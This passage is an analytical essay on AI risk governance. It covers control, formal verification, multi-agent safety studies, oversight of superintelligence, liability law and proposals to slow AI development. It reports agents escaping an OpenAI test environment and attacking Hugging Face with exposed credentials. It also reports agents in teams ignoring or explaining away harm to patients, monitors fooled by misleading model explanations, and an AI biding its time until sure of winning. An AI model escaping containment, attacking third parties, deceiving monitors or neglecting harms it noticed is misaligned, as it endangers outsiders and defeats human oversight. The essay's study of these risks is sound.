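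AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that control is valuable mainly while AI is still close to human level. It can give people time to find better solutions, and in the project's own scenario a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. But the project expects AI to improve itself until ordinary security no longer works. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into the Israeli intelligence service Mossad and everyone else. A good password will probably keep out everyone else, but nothing will keep out Mossad. Intelligence agencies face opponents of that kind, so they also check whether their own staff are secretly working for the other side, and alignment is the AI developer's equivalent of that check.

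The two sides mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them. They predict, for example, that it won't be much better than a trained person at persuading people to act against their own interests. If so, it will struggle to talk an employee into plugging in the offline backup. AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It argues that someone who had only met the people of one village could not have predicted how charismatic the world's most persuasive people are. This is a good reason to doubt that the limit is so low, but it doesn't show how high the limit is.

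Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject alignment, but they consider it a weak defence against misuse because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A model with harmful aims of its own is a different problem, and restricting access may be much less effective against it once it is capable enough to get around the restrictions.

### Guarantees that rest on proof

Restrictions fail when an opponent finds a flaw in them, and a mathematical proof can show that a particular kind of flaw doesn't exist. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only route to a guaranteed safe AI, because no intelligence can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. The paper compares such guarantees to the laws of physics. If computer chips ran only programs with a proof of safety, running any other program on them would be as impossible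 as building a perpetual-motion machine.

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose that a program takes a whole number *n* and returns 2*n* + 1. Testing it on a million numbers shows that those million answers are odd. But 2*n* is even for every whole number, so 2*n* + 1 is always odd. Real programs have too many possible inputs to test, and an attacker needs only one that makes the program fail. Eight bytes of data can take 2⁶⁴ different values, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need almost 600 years to get through them.

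Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro would let even an untrustworthy AI write programs, as long as it supplied a proof that a simple and reliable machine could check. They would extend the requirement to physical equipment. A machine that makes DNA would not produce a sequence, and a drone would not take off, without proof that safety rules were met. People would remain responsible for the specification, which states exactly what a system must and must not do.

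In 2023 the main obstacle to formally verifying software was the amount of work. Experts had spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. AI has since made verification much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

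According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), Claude turned the existing tests into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not cause crashes under certain conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, which average about 1.5 million lines per library. When Claude found bugs, it fixed them and proved the corrected version. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing was unlikely to find it.

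The proofs cover only the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, so a program that never crashes can still send a customer's records to the wrong person. RBC-Ukraine adds that the proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. If the real processor or operating system differs from the model, the guarantee may not hold.

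There can be a similar gap between a proof and the software people run. FlashProve, another Anthropic project, produces a proof that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers don't promise that the system's three versions (the research paper, the formal protocol and the running code) all match. Even if they do, the proof doesn't show whether the reply was safe.

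*On Controllability of AI* collects broader objections. A proof about the real world relies on current physics, which scientists may one day revise, and it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a very complex system that keeps adapting to unknown surroundings. The physics objection seems less urgent, because an AI is more likely to exploit something ordinary that the specification left out. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face used login credentials they had found exposed online, so a login system that provably met this specification would have let them in.

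A specification for "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to write than one for computer security, which is among the easier problems Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with. They also expect that most provably safe systems won't be neural networks, whose workings look too messy to verify. Today's proofs are therefore more useful for strengthening the barriers around an AI model than for showing what the model will do.

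### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Companies increasingly run many AI agents together, so safety also depends on how they organise the agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why models that behave well alone can behave worse in a team. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because 28 patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. A program that stayed within budget would miss at least half of the cases.

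The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the catch rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for the older Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model does alone, or from a team's results on another task.

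Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Differences in whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. These differences explained the gap in the news task less clearly.

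A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat with the sepsis task, but it didn't reliably make teams behave like a single agent. Neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. In a separate test with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead also made teams' consulting proposals more ethical.

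The study covers only Claude models, and its safety score for the sepsis task ignores cost, so a program that treated everyone would get a perfect score. The study also shows a limit of institutional structures, which, unlike an offline backup, depend on the AI's goals. A safety lead improves a team's conduct because the model in that role already tends to protect patients when it understands that this is its job. An agent that wanted to harm patients could use the same authority to make the program worse.

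### Overseers who can't follow the reasoning

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government take for granted that rulers and the people they rule have roughly comparable minds. On this view, courts and legislatures rely on that similarity even when they don't assume goodwill in those they oversee. Rost considers what would happen if people gave a superintelligence authority over a limited task, such as checking compliance with a treaty, and kept the legal power to suspend or replace it. The paper sets six conditions for such an arrangement and tests each on a human institution.

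| Condition | What it requires | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for decisions | A Wisconsin court let judges consult a secret risk score, but not let it determine a sentence |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what the institution does, demand explanations and impose penalties | Central banks publish minutes and answer to legislators, and governments can replace their leaders |
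| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators had a six-month limit, and Cincinnatus resigned as soon as the crisis was over |
| Non-domination | People can contest its decisions, so it can't interfere with them at will | Member states, a parliament and courts check the European Commission |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Twelve national parliaments objected to a European proposal in 2012, and the Commission withdrew it |
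| Resilience | The wider system can survive its failure | Governments added new layers of financial regulation after the crisis of 2008 |

None of these human institutions is perfect, but their weaknesses are often separate. For example, if a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still see whether inflation is on target and replace the bank's leaders if it isn't.

Rost argues that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would fail together under a superintelligence, because all three require overseers who can judge its work for themselves. Failing together would make layered defences much weaker. The three layers that together let through one attack in 1,000 would let through one in 10 if they always failed at the same time. The other conditions would also be hard to meet. A superintelligence would be better than any government at almost everything, so people would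 keep giving it more to do. A society that relied on a single system would then be in trouble if that system failed. Correcting the system would also depend on its willingness to accept limits that it could escape.

Some evidence of the shared weakness comes from systems far short of superintelligence. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once researchers hid the model's reasoning from it. If a developer had three monitors that all read the model's explanations, the same misleading explanation might fool all three. The experiment also suggests including some checks that don't depend on the explanation.

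Proof checking shows that an overseer doesn't always need a mind comparable to the AI's. Rocq could verify proofs from Claude that no person had time to read, and it would have rejected an invalid step however cleverly Claude argued for it. This works because the question of whether a proof is valid has an exact answer. People can also judge some decisions by their results, and Rost suggests limiting a superintelligence's authority to areas where they can do so. But a superintelligence might learn to improve the measurements without improving what they stand for, and Rost points out that it might also be the only one able to tell the difference.

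One objection is that the argument's conclusion follows from its definitions, since a system whose reasoning nobody can follow will fail any test that requires people to follow it. Rost answers that the same six conditions give mixed results for human institutions, so they aren't designed to produce failure. Those results show that the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but they don't fully answer the objection. A superintelligence might still be able to explain its decisions well enough for people to assess them, even if those people couldn't have reached the decisions themselves.

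Rost assumes a single superintelligence that at least tries to do its job, and accepts that several systems with different objectives might be able to check one another. The systems would probably need to differ in more than their assigned roles. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, every agent in a team ran on the same model, and having them review each other's work did not reliably close the safety gap.

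## Responsibility, inevitability and the choice to build

If a dam bursts during a hurricane, someone may be liable for the damage, even though nobody is liable for the hurricane. Judges have spent two centuries working out how much of a disaster to attribute to nature and how much to people, and their rules are a good test of the product framing.

### Acts of God

In English law, a defendant in a flood case can sometimes plead an act of God. The defence mainly requires that natural causes did the harm without human intervention, and that the event was so extraordinary that no reasonable person would have foreseen it and guarded against it. An ordinary winter storm does not qualify, even if it does great damage. American law is similar.

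The landowner in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876) had dammed a stream to make ornamental lakes. The heaviest rain in living memory burst the banks, and the flood carried away four bridges. The court excused her because the jury found that she had not been careless and could not have anticipated so much rain. In 1917 the House of Lords was stricter with the Scottish town of Greenock, which had changed the course of a stream to build a children's paddling pool. When the stream flooded a railway company's property after exceptional rain, the Lords held that this was not an act of God and that the town had to pay.

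An AI developer would fail the first condition, because AI has no natural cause. It would also struggle to meet the second by pleading that nobody foresaw the disaster, especially if its own chief executive had predicted it. Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in November 2026. They cite a 2015 remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

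### The man who stored water

John Rylands owned a mill in Lancashire and hired engineers and contractors to build a reservoir for it. While digging, they found old mine shafts and did not seal them properly. In December 1860, when the reservoir was partly full, the water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbouring coal mine worked by Thomas Fletcher. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself.

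The courts made Rylands pay, though Fletcher would probably have lost under the ordinary law of negligence, which required proof that Rylands had failed to take reasonable care. Mr Justice Blackburn held that anyone who brings something onto his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril", and the House of Lords agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). This is strict liability, legal responsibility for harm without proof of fault. Lord Cairns added that Rylands would have owed nothing if the water had gathered on his land naturally and run downhill. Rylands was liable because he had collected it there for a use that was not natural to the land.

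A reservoir is a better comparison for advanced AI than a hurricane. Nobody can persuade water, and all the force framing's reasons for strong walls apply to a reservoir. But a reservoir also has an owner, who chose to fill it and expected to profit from it.

It also fits better than the comparison with a person. English law usually excuses the owner of a reservoir if a stranger caused the water to escape, and a developer who describes its AI as an independent mind could argue that the AI was the stranger. California has ruled this argument out. Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the nonprofits rely on a state law that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law has long treated dangerous animals similarly. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable for its bites, even though the tiger decided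 to bite, so a court can accept that a thing has aims of its own and still hold its keeper liable.

People have sometimes avoided liability by blaming nature. In 1889 a dam owned by a club of wealthy Pittsburgh industrialists collapsed above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, and killed more than 2,200 people. Survivors who sued the club recovered nothing. The legal historian Jed Shugerman has argued that disasters like this one helped persuade American states to adopt the rule in *Rylands*, which many of their courts had at first rejected.

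The rule has limits. In 1947 the House of Lords refused to apply it to a munitions inspector hurt by a shell that exploded inside the factory, because nothing had escaped. The Lords later confined it to exceptionally dangerous things and unusual uses of land, and Australia's High Court abolished it as a separate rule in 1994. Taken literally, it hardly applies to a chatbot that gives a customer bad medical advice. It is much closer to the case of the agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test.

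American courts apply a broader version to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. The activity must carry a serious risk even when people take reasonable care, and it must not be common. Using an AI model may already be too common to qualify, but only a few companies train the most powerful ones.

### Making developers pay for risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Under negligence law, a developer that takes every customary precaution is usually not liable, but nobody yet knows which precautions would make a very capable system safe. A court is also unlikely to ask whether the developer should have trained the system at all. Treating the activity as abnormally dangerous would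 make the developer pay for harm regardless of its precautions, so it would have to consider that question itself.

The main objection to relying on liability is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe, and nobody could sue after one that killed everyone. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than $1 trillion, so its expected loss from being sued is only $1 billion. The other $9 billion of expected harm falls on everyone else.

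Weil proposes charging for the catastrophe in advance. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster. In the example, if the model has a 10% chance of causing such an accident, an extra $90 billion in damages per accident would cover the missing $9 billion.

The court would have to estimate the 1 in 1,000 figure, and these are very large sums to base on a guess. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual harm. If the accident did $100 million of damage, the award would be 900 times that amount. Weil's method also has a gap when applied to superintelligence, because it depends on small accidents happening first, and an AI that waited until it was sure of winning would not cause any.

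Strict liability could also stop people from building useful things. Suppose a medical AI would bring patients benefits worth 100 and cause harm worth 30, but its maker could earn only 20 from it. If the maker has to pay for all the harm, it will not release the system, and patients will lose the benefits. The United States faced this problem with vaccines. Lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market, so in 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault. A similar fund could work for AI systems that cause frequent but limited injuries.

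*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes applying strict liability more narrowly, to systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour that protects them from this liability. Developers could then reduce their legal risk by choosing to build something less dangerous, a choice that doesn't exist with natural forces such as the weather.

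### Why insurers are leaving

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer has an incentive to inspect a company before anything goes wrong and to charge it more if it is careless. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

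Insurers worry more about thousands of claims arriving together than about the size of any one claim. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of an AI accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130. If all the companies use the same model and a single fault affects them all, it will see no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the other. Both cases average 100 claims a year, but 10,000 claims at once would bankrupt the insurer.

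Hurricanes cause the same problem, because they destroy many insured houses at once. In this respect the comparison between AI and a storm is accurate, even though people make the AI. According to Athrappully, the nonprofits' lawsuit cites a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

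Governments have dealt with an uninsurable industry before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of American nuclear operators. The system that grew out of it requires each operator to buy as much private insurance as the market offers and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident elsewhere. This gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, but the cap leaves the public with the risk of the largest accidents.

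### The language of inevitability

Liability can influence whether a company builds advanced AI only if building it is a choice, and several critics think that describing AI as a force hides that choice. In his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan complains that executives describe AI "as if technological development were a natural force rather than a human choice". When they say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can't stop us". Describing AI as a natural force hides the particular investments, data centres and hiring decisions that make one future more likely than another.

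Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal focus more on voters. They argue that if the pace of AI is predetermined, politics is "merely a performance", and people stop asking whether they want the technology at all. In *People Have the Right to Refuse AI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Britt Paris asks why companies have to push a supposedly inevitable product so hard, and points to search engines and email services in which users struggle to turn the AI off. She recommends refusing to use it.

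O'Sullivan also argues that company leaders warn of catastrophe to present themselves as humanity's guardians and keep regulation light. This argument became more complicated in September 2026, when Altman and Elon Musk, both of whom he names, backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the industry down. But the companies still want to influence the terms. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval and only if the model was about to cause a disaster, which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The bill would also override certain state laws, such as California's, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

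Paris's case has held up less well, because part of it depends on the claim that AI barely works. If that were true, people could ignore AI and wait for the bubble to burst. The argument that people can refuse AI matters more if AI works, but then it is much harder for individual customers to refuse it, because even someone who never uses a chatbot could be harmed if an AI agent attacked a nearby hospital or power station.

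These critics sometimes confuse the claim that nobody will be able to persuade a superintelligence once it exists with the claim that nobody can prevent it from existing. Someone who uses the force framing can accept the first and reject the second, and would then have an unusually strong reason not to build a superintelligence. Companies can also deny inevitability and build anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help, "not inevitable", but also reports that the company is handing a growing share of its development work to AI.

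Talking about AI as a mind can hide the same decisions. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to laws in which "AI makes a decision", because people chose the data, objective and threshold, and other people chose to act on the result. A law could name the contractor that runs the face-matching software, the company that trained it and the error rate it must meet, instead of saying that AI verifies someone's identity.

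That is good advice for drafting laws, though Brookings goes further and says that AI systems don't possess intent. Lawmakers don't need to settle that question, but they do need a way to describe an agent that attacks a company nobody told it to attack. Knowing who configured the agent doesn't explain what it will do next. A statute can describe what the agent was trying to do and still make its developer pay for the damage, just as the law makes a tiger's owner pay for harm the tiger does.

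### When nobody is in control

The best reply to these critics is that an outcome can result entirely from human choices and still be beyond the control of any one person making them. Suppose that five companies are racing to build a powerful AI. Each adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost every company 5,000, so the total risk is 10%. Dropping out would cost a company 250 in lost business. A company that stops alone reduces its expected loss from a disaster by only 100 (2% of 5,000), so it ends up 150 worse off. Each company therefore keeps going, and to people outside the industry the race looks like an unstoppable force of nature.

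*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to all of society. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, that need weakens. A company that keeps employing people will lose to one that doesn't, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that no longer need workers can still lobby governments, and governments can still shape culture. People could permanently lose their influence without any AI planning to take it.

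No single AI has to be misaligned for this to happen, so better alignment of each system would not necessarily prevent it. Like Wolfram's argument from unpredictability, this supports a version of the force framing that doesn't depend on any one AI's goals. The paper describes how this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Institutions can also resist the pressure, as governments did when they banned child labour that individual factory owners found profitable.

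The comparison with a storm fails because a rule could stop all five companies. If they stop together, each loses the same 250 in business but avoids a 10% chance of losing 5,000, so each is 250 better off on average. They would therefore vote for the rule, even though none of them would stop alone. Traffic jams are similar. No driver can end one by staying at home, but when Stockholm began charging cars to enter the city centre in 2006, traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves voluntarily, but it gives little reason to doubt that legislation would work.

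*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the opportunity to legislate may not last, since a government that no longer needed its citizens might not want to protect them. For now, companies have a little more freedom than the model allows. After Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

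### Technologies that people held back

Thierry (2026), in a series of social media posts, lists technologies that people called unstoppable and then stopped or confined. In 1974, biologists who had just learned to splice DNA from different organisms paused some of their own experiments. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety rules, and American government guidelines followed in 1976. The scientists resumed most of the work under those rules, and by 1982 patients were using insulin from genetically engineered bacteria. The scientists lost little by pausing. Their profession was also small and depended heavily on public grants, so funders could enforce the rules by withholding money.

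Human cloning has been off limits for longer. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries then banned human reproductive cloning, and there is still no credible report of a cloned person. People give up little by obeying these bans. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so cloning a person would have been very risky, and few people want a clone.

The ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent for rival countries. According to Thierry, China was marketing a laser designed to blind soldiers when it and the other major powers agreed to ban such weapons in 1995. But armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy, so they gave up very little.

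A list of successes can't show how often restraint works. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when balloons made poor bombers. A later conference renewed the ban in 1907, but several powers, including France and Germany, did not join, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War. Restraint seems to be easiest when the technology is worth little or has a good substitute.

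By that standard, AI is a hard case. Its makers expect it to be worth trillions of dollars, and governments expect it to decide wars. A ban is also harder to define for AI than for human cloning, because AI capability rises gradually, while everyone can recognise a cloned baby. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban "artificial superintelligence". Their definition includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A regulator would have to decide which tests count, and a developer would have an incentive to stay just below the line.

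Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in value. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and Thierry points out that only nine have them today. Treaties and export controls slowed the spread of a weapon that many governments wanted, though they didn't lead the countries that already had it to give it up.

AI also has a bottleneck, as bombs do with enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and only a handful of companies make them. Aguirre would use this bottleneck to enforce legal caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, partly through security features built into the chips. But chips can be diverted. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China, and he said he had been unaware of it. Caps would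 also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. And a trained model, unlike a bomb, can be copied in hours.

### Proposals to slow down

In November 2026, Alexandr Wang of Meta questioned whether superintelligence is inevitable. He was reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic who had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude's help. Wang warned that people could lose control to a system "1,000 times smarter" than they are, and called on the industry to leave its default path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of this but complained, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wants an immediate stop to training new frontier models and negotiations with China to make the halt international.

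On 30 November, Amodei made a more specific proposal, asking Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and set safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor and that Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exemption for safety research.

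The comparison with a control rod is apt because the wait slows development most when development is fastest. If a model needs 180 days to help produce the next one, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half, to 270 days. If AI cuts the work to 10 days, the same wait makes the cycle ten times as long, at 100 days. However fast the research becomes, there can be only about four generations a year. But the rule does not limit how much more capable each generation is than the last.

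Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible.

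In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the bills now before Congress. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A federal AI centre could limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost at once.

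The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is close to *Rylands*, except that the injured party is a stranger to the company rather than the owner of a neighbouring mine. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley had already drawn on product liability law in their AI LEAD Act of 2025, which would define AI systems as products and include strict liability among the claims that people could bring, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A defect claim suits a stranger less well than a customer whose chatbot gave dangerous advice, because an expert would have to explain what was defective about a network that nobody fully understands.

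Rather than wait for Congress, the nonprofits have asked a San Francisco court to stop the five companies from developing anything more capable than their best current models, arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They argue in their complaint that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable". This is the product framing in its purest form, but the suit may not succeed. The California law they are using generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves have lost money or property, and a judge may think that elected politicians should make a decision of this size.

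Some opponents of limits don't believe in the danger. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" in September, and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress shouldn't rush. The administration has since become more willing to intervene, and Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

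Others accept that there is a danger but distrust the remedy. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, points out that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would be able to switch it off. He also expects the rules to protect rich companies from competition, because only they can afford to comply. Both problems are common in regulation and have known partial solutions, such as judicial review of the regulator and exemptions for small firms, so they are better reasons to change the proposals than to abandon them.

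The objection about China is harder to meet, because an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If American companies waited an extra 90 days with each generation of models and Chinese developers didn't, a 6-month lead would be gone after two generations and a 12-month lead after four. He proposes pairing the wait with tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres. To preserve the lead, the controls would have to delay Chinese developers by about as much as the law delays American ones. Otherwise, the United States would need an agreement with China, which Amodei also wants it to seek.
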